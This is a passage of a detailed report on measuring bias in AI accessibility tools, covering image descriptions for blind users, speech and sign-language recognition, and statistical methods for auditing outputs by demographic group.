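Hirota and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't infer what someone knows or likes from their face. Simplifying an explanation of machine learning because the user looks like a woman relies on the stereotype that women know less about it. Adapting to the user can still be helpful, since people may enjoy a story whose hero resembles them and a good teacher adjusts to the pupil. The researchers don't score whether a character's gender or race matches the user's. They also leave out age, because simpler explanations for children are reasonable.

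The reply is convincing for explanations and exam questions, but less so for stories. Suppose a model gives women stories with female heroes, which the researchers allow, and makes female heroes nurses regardless of the user's gender. Women will then get more stories about nurses because the model stereotypes its characters, even though it has assumed nothing about the users' own jobs. Comparing only stories with female heroes, across male and female users, would separate stereotypes about characters from stereotypes about users.

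OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* made a similar comparison using people's names instead of images. It covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups in text conversations, mainly in English. Names and faces are different cues, so a model that responds the same way to the names Emily and James may still respond differently to their photographs.

### Asking what someone looks like

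The user-photo test avoids refusals because it never asks a model to describe anyone, though a description may be what a blind user most wants. A model could score zero on all three tasks and still mention women's looks and men's jobs, call a stranger threatening because of his skin colour, or refuse to describe him at all.

Companies have known about this need for years. In the *GPTV System Card*, which covers an image-reading model from 2023, OpenAI hoped that blind people would someday be able to identify people as sighted people do, with privacy and bias addressed. In a sample of early testers' prompts, 20% were requests for general explanations or descriptions of an image, including "who is this?"

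A better test could combine existing methods and images. Hirota and colleagues note that plain requests to describe an image avoid refusals, but they reject this approach because the images' backgrounds differ between groups. Matched images largely solve that problem. A tester could give an app the ten versions of each FOCUS photograph and ask, as a blind user might, "Who is in front of me, and what are they doing?" The app should mention the same objects and actions each time. The tester could then count, for each group, how often the app mentions looks, age, race or occupation, how often it guesses at mood or character, and how often it declines to answer.

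The test should also include blurred, dark and cut-off pictures. To keep the ten versions matched, the tester would have to blur, darken or crop them all in exactly the same way after editing the faces.

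## Applying the same measurements to captions, speech and sign language

Tools that turn speech into text are easier to score than tools that describe people, because testers can compare the output with what the speaker said. Testers otherwise audit them in much the same way, by choosing groups, looking for confounders and checking that they have enough recordings. Voice-control software processes the user's own speech, but captioning software usually transcribes other people's, so a deaf reader gets worse captions whenever a colleague or relative belongs to a group whose speech the software transcribes badly.

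### Word error rate

The standard measure is word error rate, which counts the fewest changes that turn the correct transcript into the software's version:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a pharmacist says "never take two tablets with milk" and the caption reads "take ten tablets with the milk". The caption drops "never", replaces "two" with "ten" and adds "the", so the rate is 3/6, or 50%. Because software can add any number of words, the rate can exceed 100%.

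All three errors count equally, although only two are dangerous. Measures that compare meaning can also miss errors. In one example from *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), a model transcribed "you're a bully" as "your your bullet", and the transcript still scored 0.84 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning.

### Racial disparities in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers, using recordings matched by age, gender and length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, and it was highest for Black men, at 41%. The rate exceeded 50%, a level at which a transcript may be useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the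 White speakers'.

The researchers also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and White speakers. The systems still made about twice as many errors for Black speakers, which suggests that the disparity came more from pronunciation and rhythm than from vocabulary or grammar.

All the White speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region may explain part of the gap. The interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, which had the highest error rates, were also on cassette tapes from 2004. But errors rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a recording. Speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their error rates were close to those of the Californians.

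Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition failures made African American users feel othered.

### Dialect, accent and age in newer systems

Newer systems still show a racial gap. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine freely available models, five of which use a large language model to write the transcript. On Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset of about 26,500 recordings from the United States, Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. The last column of the table shows the highest error rate among seven ethnic groups divided by the lowest.

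| Model | Black | White | Asian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 1.58 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.03 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.3% | 3.13 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors for Black speakers, but its ratio is nearly twice that of Wav2Vec2-large, which made the most errors for every group. Most of the error rates are far below those in the 2020 study, but Fair-Speech contains prompted recordings, which are easier to transcribe than interviews, so the difference between the two studies doesn't measure how much the technology has improved.

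The accent results come from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% for Indian accents, 7.5% for US accents and 3.6% for Canadian ones. On Indian accents it did worse than the smaller Whisper-medium (13.2%) because it invented text. It turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", and in another recording it repeated "the 1st day of" many times. Without the words each model added, the rates would be about 9.4% for Whisper-large-v3 and 11.7% for Whisper-medium. One repeated phrase can add dozens of words, so a few of the 511 recordings may account for much of the difference.

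A deaf reader can spot a loop but may well believe a fluent sentence that nobody said, and may blame the speaker for it.

Pauses can widen the gap between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its earlier level, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Oddly, longer silences had much less effect on the gap.

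Which age groups have higher error rates depends on the model and the recordings. On Fair-Speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). On Common Voice, Whisper-large-v3 had a higher error rate for people in their twenties (13.4%) than for people in their fifties (9.7%). Neither comparison includes speakers over 65. The gender gap also varies between datasets. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate was more than twice as high for men as for women on Fair-Speech, but the same for both on Common Voice.

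Developers often shrink a speech model to make it faster or cheaper to run. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of a speech model that processes sound. Removing two of its 32 layers lowered the average error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. A developer who checked only the average would have missed that increase. The researchers trained each version only once, so the 0.9-point rise could be due to random variation in training.

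Removing eight layers raised the word error rate to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, widening the gap between them from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio stayed at about two because errors roughly doubled for both groups. These results are harder to dismiss because a caption reader can still get something from a transcript with a quarter of its words wrong, but very little from one with half wrong.

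### Speech impairments and voice control

Some people with motor impairments can operate a phone or computer only by voice, and the same condition may affect their speech. Dysarthria is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy or stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria.

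| Severity | Speakers | Best service's error rate | Worst service's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

At these rates, if errors in different words were independent, the best service would get a whole four-word voice command right roughly 96% of the time for speakers with mild dysarthria, 46% for moderate and 5% for severe. Real systems can do better by matching speech to a short list of commands. The study can't show how much better, because it left out phrases of one or two words, such as "stop".

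With so few speakers, the averages are a poor guide for any individual. Among the four people with severe dysarthria, the average error rate across services ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%, so a person choosing a service should try it with their own voice. Settings also affect accuracy. GPT-4o's error rate for severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9% when the researchers asked for a word-for-word English transcript, mainly because it stopped switching to other languages.

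*Cripping AI* (2026) reports that voice commands and automatic captions often work badly for people who stutter. This is hard to measure because stuttered speech has two valid transcripts. If someone says "and I got I I got it", a tester can score the software against those exact words or against the intended sentence, "and I got it".

Toyin and colleagues scored 11 models on 3,430 clips, against both the words speakers intended and the exact words they said. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 was best at the intended words, with an error rate of 13.9%. Another NVIDIA model was best at the exact words (17.2%) but came fifth for the intended ones (27.4%). People who dictate messages usually want the intended words, as do most caption readers, while a speech therapist needs the exact words, including repetitions. The study shows which models suit each purpose, but it has no comparison group of fluent speakers,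 so it doesn't measure how much higher error rates are for the speakers it tested.

### Four models that see and hear

Some newer models handle text, images, audio and video in one system. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, April 2026) compared four of them, using 120 samples per group for images and audio and 20 per group for video. Disparities were generally larger for audio than for images and video. The clearest comparison is on guessing a person's gender, because the models did this from both faces and voices in the same dataset, Casual Conversations v2. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

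| Model | Women's faces | Men's faces | Women's voices | Men's voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3 | 96.7 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3n | 95.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 55.0 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 1.7 |

Phi-4 had the largest gap because it called almost every voice female. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will always seem to favour the group that answer fits. Gemini showed a similar pattern with age. It guessed to within five years for 95.0% of speakers aged 18 to 29, but for at most 25.8% of any older group. On Common Voice it answered "35" for about half the clips, so it was right for 90.0% of people in their thirties and for nobody over 50.

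Results differed between groups on some image tasks. When asked to judge skin tone in an older set of videos, three of the four models were right for at most 2.5% of people with the darkest skin type, even though Elobaid counted answers one type away as correct.

The video results look fairer, but the reported samples are too small to confirm it. Gemini scored 85.3% for women and 82.6% for men in recognising actions such as walking or waving. With 20 clips per group and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on that gap is about 25 points. The stated sample size is also doubtful, since 20 clips scored right or wrong can only give multiples of 5%.

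Transcription accuracy matters more to people reading captions than guesses about a speaker's age or gender, but Elobaid broke down the transcription results only by language. On short Common Voice clips, Gemini's word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, was 84.7% in Spanish and 82.4% in English but 43.3% in Tamil and 35.7% in Telugu. Phi-4 scored −113% in Telugu because it made more errors than there were words. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since Tamil and Telugu often use one long word where English uses several, and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong.

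Transcription errors also affected English speakers. Gemma produced Russian transcripts for 19.2% of the English recordings in one dataset, apparently because the passage that participants read aloud mentioned Saint Petersburg.

### The same recording with different faces

A model that watches the speaker's lips can follow speech better in a noisy room, but the speaker's appearance may then affect the transcript. *You Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, May 2026) tested this with a speech version of the matched-image test. It used 150 English recordings, 50 each with Indian, UK and US accents, and 500 photographs of faces, 50 men and 50 women from each of five ethnic groups. Software animated every face to speak every recording, which produced 75,000 videos.

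All groups of faces are paired with the same 150 recordings, so the words, voices, accents and sound quality are identical across groups. Any consistent difference in error rate must come from the picture. Ordinary videos couldn't isolate this effect, because people who look different usually sound different too.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and mWhisper-Flamingo, a specialised lip-reading model, with clean audio and with a babble of voices in the background. The table shows some of the gaps between the faces on which the models made the most and the fewest errors.

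| Model | Accent and sound | Most errors | Fewest errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mWhisper-Flamingo | Indian, clean | Indian men | Asian men | 4.05 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | US, noisy | Indian men | Asian women | 3.95 |
| Gemini | Indian, noisy | Asian men | White men | 2.73 |
| Gemini | Indian, clean | Indian men | White men | 1.19 |
| Gemini | US, clean | Asian men | Asian women | 0.26 |

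After a correction for multiple comparisons, the largest gap was statistically significant in eight of the 12 combinations of two models, three accents and two noise levels. The last gap in the table was not significant.

The animation software could still cause some of these gaps if it produces less natural lip movements for some faces. Nachesa and colleagues repeated the test with still photographs and again found significant gaps. They concluded that the bias has nothing to do with the animation, but this goes too far because the disadvantaged groups changed. With Indian accents and clean sound, mWhisper-Flamingo made the most errors for Indian faces when they moved and the fewest when they were still. There is good evidence that faces affect transcripts, but only weak evidence about which groups would get worse captions in real video.

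When the sound was clean, adding video raised Gemini's error rate more than the differences between faces did. With Indian accents, its error rate was 7.2% from sound alone and 10.8% with video. Captioning software that uses only sound avoids both problems, though video can improve accuracy when the sound is noisy.

### Sign-language recognition

There is little evidence on sign language. The most detailed study, *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models* by Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani (2024), uses ASL Citizen, a dataset of 83,399 videos in which 52 people demonstrate single signs from American Sign Language (ASL). The models had to identify the sign in each video from 2,731 possibilities, as in a video dictionary search, which is much easier than following a signed conversation.

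One model works from the video and the other from the positions of points on the body and hands. The first recognised 59.1% of women's signs and 67.8% of men's, and the second recognised 52.0% and 68.4%. But the test videos came from only six women and five men, and accuracy differed by more than 15 points between individuals. If one of the five men had scored 20 points lower, the men's average would have fallen by four points. Women's videos also tended to be shorter than men's videos of the same sign, and both models did worse on unusually short or long videos.

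Both models were more accurate on average when the signer's skin looked lighter, even though darker tones were more common in the dataset. Participants hadn't stated their race, so Atwell and colleagues used software to estimate skin tone from one frame of each video. The software often misclassified colour videos as black and white, and could assign the same person different skin tones in different videos. Poor lighting could both darken the skin and hide the hands, which would produce this pattern without any bias against darker-skinned signers.

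Accuracy was highest for people in their twenties and sixties, but 11 signers across four age groups are too few to show a trend with age.

Regional variety is the least studied of these factors. Black ASL and Canadian ASL are distinct dialects, and a model trained on other signers might misidentify or miss their signs. Participants in ASL Citizen named their home states, and more came from the Northeast than from any other region, but the study's main analysis doesn't compare accuracy by region.

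Research on other sign languages has similar gaps. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* (2024) describes a system trained on signers from across Germany, most of them White, and states that it doesn't address how communities elsewhere sign. In later tests, the system was less accurate for signers who were not in its training data. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder et al., 2024), a Deaf-led review of 101 papers, found that the field rarely uses representative datasets and that hearing researchers who don't sign still dominate it.

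## What reading a sample of outputs can and cannot show

A common way to check a tool for bias is to read a sample of its outputs. For example, a developer might read a few dozen descriptions of people, find nothing offensive and report that the tool shows no bias. This kind of qualitative check, which doesn't count errors by group, can reveal types of error that nobody had thought to measure, but it is a poor way to show that a tool treats two groups equally.

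### Why a clean read-through proves little

A disparity is a difference between two sets of outputs, and it can exist even when every output looks fine on its own. On FHIBE, for example, CLIP gave gender-neutral labels to people who use "he/him" far more often than to people who use "she/her". Nobody would object to any one of those labels, so a reader could notice the pattern only by counting the labels for each group.

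Readers also miss patterns that they expect or aren't looking for. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people saw a prototype emotion-recognition system and images used to train it. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. Most participants said they noticed no bias. They tended to notice it only when the system made visible mistakes, such as misreading the expressions of Black people. Black participants were more likely than white ones to see a problem, mainly when the unhappy faces were Black. These were laypeople looking at training images, and a professional auditor reading descriptions would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason to worry about a team whose members all come from the same group and read for offensive mistakes.

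Omissions are even harder to spot, because the text contains no trace of them. In *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), a blind user of Seeing AI reported that the app read out the words beside a checkbox without mentioning the checkbox. Anyone reading that output would find a correct transcript. Seeing the image helps only if the reader also knows what the user wanted. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from social media in which Be My AI described eggs in a frying pan in accurate detail. The user wanted to know whether any shell had fallen in, and had to ask.

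A sample is also limited by which outputs researchers can obtain. Xie and colleagues wanted real outputs from Be My AI, but only four of their 14 interviewees supplied any, for a total of 22 descriptions. Some of the others had none to share, and some withheld theirs because the pictures were personal, such as those showing their faces. The researchers found another 28 descriptions in public posts, some possibly from the company's own account. A collection like this will tend to include few descriptions of private photographs of people, which are the most important ones for an audit of bias.

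Researchers sometimes remove the worst outputs on purpose. For *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked blind and low-vision people to rate navigation advice, after removing questions whose descriptions were poor or contained invented details. That makes sense in a study of which style people prefer, but it means readers can learn little about the tool's failures from the favourable ratings.

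### Twenty outputs per group

Even a perfect reader with a random sample can easily miss a large gap. Suppose a tool fails on 2% of photographs of one group and 6% of photographs of another, and a developer reads 20 outputs for each. If f is the failure rate, the chance of exactly k failures among 20 outputs is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 20 outputs fail. For zero failures, the formula reduces to 0.98²⁰ = 0.668 for the better-served group and 0.94²⁰ = 0.290 for the other. The chance that none of the 40 outputs fails is 0.668 × 0.290, or about 19%.

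The developer will also be misled if both groups have the same number of failures or the better-served group has more. The chance of any of these results is a sum over every possible number of failures in the better-served group. Each term is the probability of that number multiplied by the probability that the worse-served group has that many or fewer.

| Failures in the 2% group | Chance of that number | Chance that the 6% group has no more | Product |
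|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 29.0% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 66.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 88.5% | 4.7% |
| 3 or more | 0.7% | at least 97% | 0.7% |

The products add up to about 43%, which is the share of checks in which the group with three times as many failures appears to do no worse. In about 12% of all checks, it appears to do better.

A sample with no failures also sets only a loose upper limit on the tool's failure rate. A tool that fails 14% of the time would still produce 20 outputs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ = 0.049). Readers also miss some failures. If a reader spots only half of them, failure rates of 2% and 6% appear to be 1% and 3%, and the chance of finding no failures in 40 outputs rises from 19% to 44%.

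Reading 100 outputs per group cuts the chance of seeing no disadvantage from 43% to about 10%. The earlier sample-size formula gives about 370 outputs per group, which is a lot to read carefully but feasible.

### What users report about descriptions of people

Reading a sample of outputs is still useful because people who use a tool every day can point out problems that a scoring sheet doesn't cover.

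Xie and colleagues interviewed ten blind and four low-vision users of Be My AI. Of the nine who assessed how it described people, eight had encountered problems. Three reported errors about gender. In one case, the app mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. In another, it called a woman with short hair only "a person". Two participants reported problems with age. One objected that the app had called someone an old woman because of her grey hair, and would have preferred "a woman with grey hair".

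Both "a person" and "an old woman" would probably pass a check for factual errors, but the interviews show why a user might mind. Testers can follow up on the interviews by measuring whether a tool leaves out the word "woman" more often when a woman's hair is short. Similarly, CLIP often misgendered people in FHIBE whose hair didn't fit the stereotype. The two studies used different models and very different methods, so their agreement makes hair a good candidate for a proper test.

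But eight out of nine is not an error rate, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and those contacts' acquaintances, and asked people to recall problems from months of use. The complaints also vary in seriousness. One participant complained that the app had overestimated their daughter's age by a year.

Participants also disagreed about what the app should say. One was pleased to learn from a description that a friend was East Asian, which sighted people would have known at once. The app often added guesses about mood, such as that a cat looked peaceful and happy. One user wanted only the facts, while another liked the guesses but wanted to be able to change them. A single accuracy score cannot settle this disagreement, because the two users want different things from the same picture.

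### Where blind people can check an answer

Users can complain only about errors they notice, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people about how they discover errors in the autumn of 2023. All of them used Seeing AI and only seven used the newer Be My AI, so most of the errors they described came from older software, but their ways of checking for errors are probably less outdated.

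Many participants first tried an app in places they already knew. One photographed the shelves of a familiar bar, and the app named brands that the bar didn't sell. Others relied on touch and sound. When an app suggested that a package was ice pops or ice cream bars, its owner could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another participant was fairly sure from the fabric that a shirt the app called light blue was the lavender one. People also asked sighted friends, colleagues or drivers, or tried a second app. To check a phone extension that Be My AI had read out, one participant called it and reached the school counsellor.

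These methods don't always work. One participant got conflicting descriptions of a room from two apps, one mentioning a clock and the other a hat, and couldn't tell which was right. Another suspected that Be My AI had listed a grill's buttons in the wrong order, but couldn't cross-check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of words. Participants often couldn't tell whether the app had made a mistake or the camera had been pointing the wrong way. They tended to avoid AI for tasks where errors were likely and hard to check, such as looking for stains on clothes or describing pictures.

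A blind user can't check by touch whether the woman in a photograph is a doctor, as they might check what is in a tin. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear much more about errors in descriptions of tins and shirts than about errors in descriptions of people, even if the descriptions of people are worse.

Users caught some cultural errors only because they already knew the answer. Seeing AI described the picture on a Cambodian participant's T-shirt as an animal, when it was an Apsara, a dancer who wears a crown. The participant knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it, but someone hearing about a stranger's shirt would have had no reason to doubt the app. Another participant tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side. The app didn't support Arabic, and the Arabic text seemed to keep it from reading the English as well.

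Telling Be My AI about a mistake didn't always help. It called one participant's white cane a hiking pole, and repeated that answer when the participant asked whether it might be a white cane. This is a single case, but it fits a much larger study by Massiceti and colleagues, which found that CLIP recognises disability objects poorly.

### Reading every entry in a diary study

The two-week study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues shows how much more researchers can learn when they read everything and keep counts. The 20 participants produced 551 diary entries and asked 626 follow-up questions. Three researchers coded two of the diaries together to agree on the rules, then divided the rest. One of them reviewed all the codes, and two checked the revisions.

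For each question, the researchers first decided whether the photograph contained enough evidence to answer it. A photograph can usually show whether a cat is asleep, but not what it is feeling. They then scored the answers to the 549 answerable questions, using separate codes for correct, partly correct, partly incorrect and wholly wrong answers, and for refusals, technical failures and replies that ignored the question. Without the last three codes, refusals could have been counted as errors or left out of the data.

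The counts showed that the app had more trouble reading text or graphics than answering questions about visual features such as colour. Of the replies to 156 reading requests, 34.6% contained something false and another 17.9% were refusals, while 77.1% of the answers about visual features were correct. But the 22.2% error rate for follow-up questions covers only answerable ones. The researchers saw the app give confident answers about illegible text, so users probably heard more false statements than that rate implies.

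Reading the conversations also showed that the app refused requests inconsistently. It repeatedly declined to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, while two others got information about their own appearance without difficulty. A fourth accidentally got past the restriction by making a typing error in a request to describe a man. The wording and the picture evidently mattered, so these cases can't show that the app treated some groups of users differently. They do suggest a test in which researchers submit the same request in several wordings with photographs of different people.

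Even this study can show almost nothing about how the app described different groups. Describing people was the goal in only 0.62% of entries, after an adjustment that kept the heaviest users from dominating. An auditor could read all 551 entries and find only a handful of descriptions of people, far too few to compare by race or gender.

### Disagreement about what counts as an error

Counting errors in descriptions of people requires first deciding what a correct description is. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compared the policies of Facebook, which had generated image descriptions automatically since 2016, with the guidelines of two American museums. The policies may have changed since, but there is still disagreement about how people should be described.

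| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt design museum | Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Never named | Named if "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | Named if clearly evident and verifiable |
| Race | Apparently named if the model was confident enough | Named if known and verified | Named if obvious and known |
| Skin tone | No public policy | Described if clearly visible | Described if clearly visible |
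| Age | "Baby" and "child" allowed, "young" removed | Described | Described |

"A woman on a bench" is an error under Facebook's rule, while "a person on a bench" may be an error under Cooper Hewitt's if the woman's gender is plain to see. Two careful readers could therefore report opposite results from the same outputs.

Hanley and colleagues distinguish three kinds of doubt that such policies tend to treat as one. First, a model may be inaccurate. Facebook dealt with this by requiring about 80% confidence before it showed a label, and up to 98% for sensitive ones. Second, a category such as race may have no fixed boundary or may not be visible in a picture, and no confidence threshold can fix that. Third, a detail may be accurate and visible but irrelevant. A model can recognise a wheelchair reliably, but mentioning it may be essential in one photograph and intrusive in another.

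Bennett and colleagues interviewed screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and 24 of 25 thought that automatic descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance instead of presuming identity. Listeners could then draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do. Hanley and colleagues see the appeal of this approach but point out that somebody still chooses which details to mention. A sighted person picks up dozens of subtle cues, while a blind person who hears only "person, red nail polish" has to base any guess about gender on the nail polish. People also notice features such as skin tone partly because society sorts people by them, so a list of visible features isn't neutral.

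Whichever policy a company adopts, its tool should apply it equally, and an auditor can check that by reading outputs, without deciding which policy is best. An app that says "woman" for women and "person" for men breaks Facebook's rule when it describes women, and probably breaks the museums' rules when it describes men whose gender is just as evident. The company has to write its policy down first, or readers will each apply their own.

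### Language models as judges

Reading hundreds of outputs is slow, so developers often have another language model do it. These models' judgments agreed well with people's on some of the narrow tasks described earlier, such as picking the more technical of two explanations, but deciding whether a description is good enough for a blind user is harder.

Kim and colleagues tried to build a judge for that purpose. Blind and low-vision participants first rated navigation advice on whether it reduced fear, whether they could act on it, and whether it was complete and concise. There were too few of them to rate thousands of examples, so the researchers turned these criteria into things a sighted person could check in a photograph. "Fear", for instance, became a check for physical hazards and invented details. Twenty-five sighted annotators then scored the advice used for testing. GPT-4o mini scored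 about 1,570 training examples, and it had also polished the advice in them.

The resulting judge was faster than earlier judges and matched human scores more closely. Most of those human scores came from sighted people, though, so the test mainly shows that the judge can reproduce the scores sighted people give when they apply blind people's criteria. That may be good enough for spotting a missing distance or a wrong direction, but it is weaker evidence about whether a blind pedestrian would find the advice reassuring.

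For an audit of bias, a judge's overall accuracy matters less than whether it is equally accurate for every group. Take the tool that fails 2% of the time for one group and 6% for the other. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the failures in the first group but only 50% in the second, and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs in both. It will report failure rates of:

- 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.8% for the first group
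- 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 4.9% for the second

A real gap of 4 points appears as a gap of about 1. Slightly more than half of the flags in the first group are false alarms, because good outputs are much more common than bad ones.

This kind of uneven accuracy is plausible because a judge may have learned from much the same web data as the tool. If neither model recognises an Apsara's crown, the judge will accept the tool's description of an animal. A developer can look for the problem by having people re-read a random sample from each group, including outputs that the judge passed. Checking only the flagged outputs would reveal the judge's false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

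### Automatic caption scores

Instead of reading the descriptions, researchers can score each one with a formula, which takes less work. Some formulas compare the description with captions written by people, so the ranking of models can depend on who wrote those captions, as the cultural captions for VizWiz showed. Kapur and Kreiss also found such scores biased against the preferences of blind users. Other formulas, such as CLIPScore, don't need human captions and measure how well the text matches the image, usually with the embeddings of a model like CLIP.

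An and colleagues compared several scores of this second kind with people's ratings. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently a score and people rank pairs of descriptions in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. On a standard set of sighted people's ratings, the CLIP-based score reached 0.51, which means it matched people's order in about three quarters of pairs, ignoring ties. On the overall ratings by blind and low-vision people, it was −0.02. The best existing score on these ratings, based on a model called BLIP, reached 0.10, as did the score the researchers had trained for this purpose.

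The comparison is limited by its sample of only 98 descriptions. Two unrelated sets of scores that size would produce a tau at least as far from zero as 0.10 about 14% of the time, so a tau of 0.10 is only weak evidence of any relationship, though a relationship as strong as the one for sighted people is very unlikely. The descriptions were also long pieces of navigation advice, which caption scores would measure poorly whoever did the rating. Finally, pairs of blind participants who answered the same questions agreed only 22% to 41% of the time, and no formula can closely match raters who differ that much.

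A more basic objection to any score computed only from an image and a text is that it ignores where the image appears. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) reports experiments in which the value of a description to blind and low-vision people depended on that context. A photograph of a woman in a park might need a description of her coat on a shopping site and of the park on a travel site, but CLIPScore gives each description the same score on both sites.

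Image-text similarity scores can help sort a large collection, for example by finding descriptions that hardly match their images. Using them to compare groups is riskier. CLIP gives lower similarity scores to photographs of poor homes, so a CLIP-based score could rate equally good descriptions of those homes lower. It could also miss errors in descriptions of white canes, because CLIP itself often fails to recognise them.

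### A procedure that makes reading useful

Reading outputs in a more structured way can yield much better evidence in the same number of hours. Blind users should help write the list of errors to look for, since sighted developers are unlikely to think of missing checkboxes or of advice to "put the label in the frame" that never explains how. Companies should pay these users. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* described giving feedback as tiring and asked for paid interviews instead of constant requests inside the app. The group should include people who differ in language, background and other disabilities, because English-speaking users would probably have missed the errors involving the Quran and the Apsara.

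Next, the tester takes a random sample of the same size from each group, drawing from everything the tool produced for that group, including refusals and attempts that users abandoned. If one group is rare, a random sample of the whole collection would contain only a few of its outputs, so the tester has to sample each group separately.

Readers should then work without knowing which group an output belongs to. This is difficult when the outputs describe people, because both the text and the picture reveal the group. Splitting the questions partly solves this.

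| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the description name gender, race or age? | Word search |
| Does it mention looks, or a job? | Text alone, with words like "she" and "woman" masked |
| Does it guess at mood, character or health? | Text alone, masked |
| Did the tool decline to answer, wholly or in part? | Text alone, masked |
| Does it say anything the photograph contradicts? | Text beside the photograph |
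| Does it leave out something the user asked for? | Text beside the photograph and the user's question |

Readers can't answer the last two questions without seeing what the person looks like. As *ContextRef* (2023) points out, sighted people can judge whether a description is true only after they have seen the image. The tester can at least shuffle the groups together and not tell readers which groups the audit will compare.

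A reader judging a description needs the user's question as much as the picture. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), readers compared two descriptions of each photograph, mainly on whether they answered a question that a blind person had asked about it. The models hadn't seen the question. Three researchers first compared their judgements and settled the criteria, and two of them then judged the remaining 62 cases. They also agreed on rules for when neither description answered the question, such as preferring one that explained a problem with the picture over one that was confidently wrong.

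Two people should read every output independently, before they discuss any of them. Simple percentage agreement is a misleading way to report the result when errors are rare. If each reader flags 4% of outputs at random, they will agree on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agree on 95% of outputs, kappa is (0.95 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.35, which is poor. The tester should report kappa for each question and each group, since readers may agree about gender but not mood, or may find one group's photographs harder to judge.

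Readers may disagree about an output because one of them misread it or because they have different preferences. If two readers disagree about whether a label says 100 mg or 200 mg, they need to look again. The blind participants in An and colleagues' study disagreed about preferences, such as whether to give distances in steps or metres and whether colours were helpful. Two who could remember seeing liked to hear about colours, while others found them irrelevant. Averaging their answers would produce a description tailored to none of them. Preferences are better left out of the error count and reported separately, as settings a user might want to change.

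Finally, the tester counts each kind of error for each group and reports the totals with their margins of error. With 20 outputs per group, the margins will usually be too wide to show whether error rates differ between groups. But reading the outputs may have revealed a pattern worth testing, such as the app calling two short-haired women "a person". The next step is to count how often that happens in a larger set of new photographs, because the outputs that suggested the pattern can't also serve as an independent test of it.

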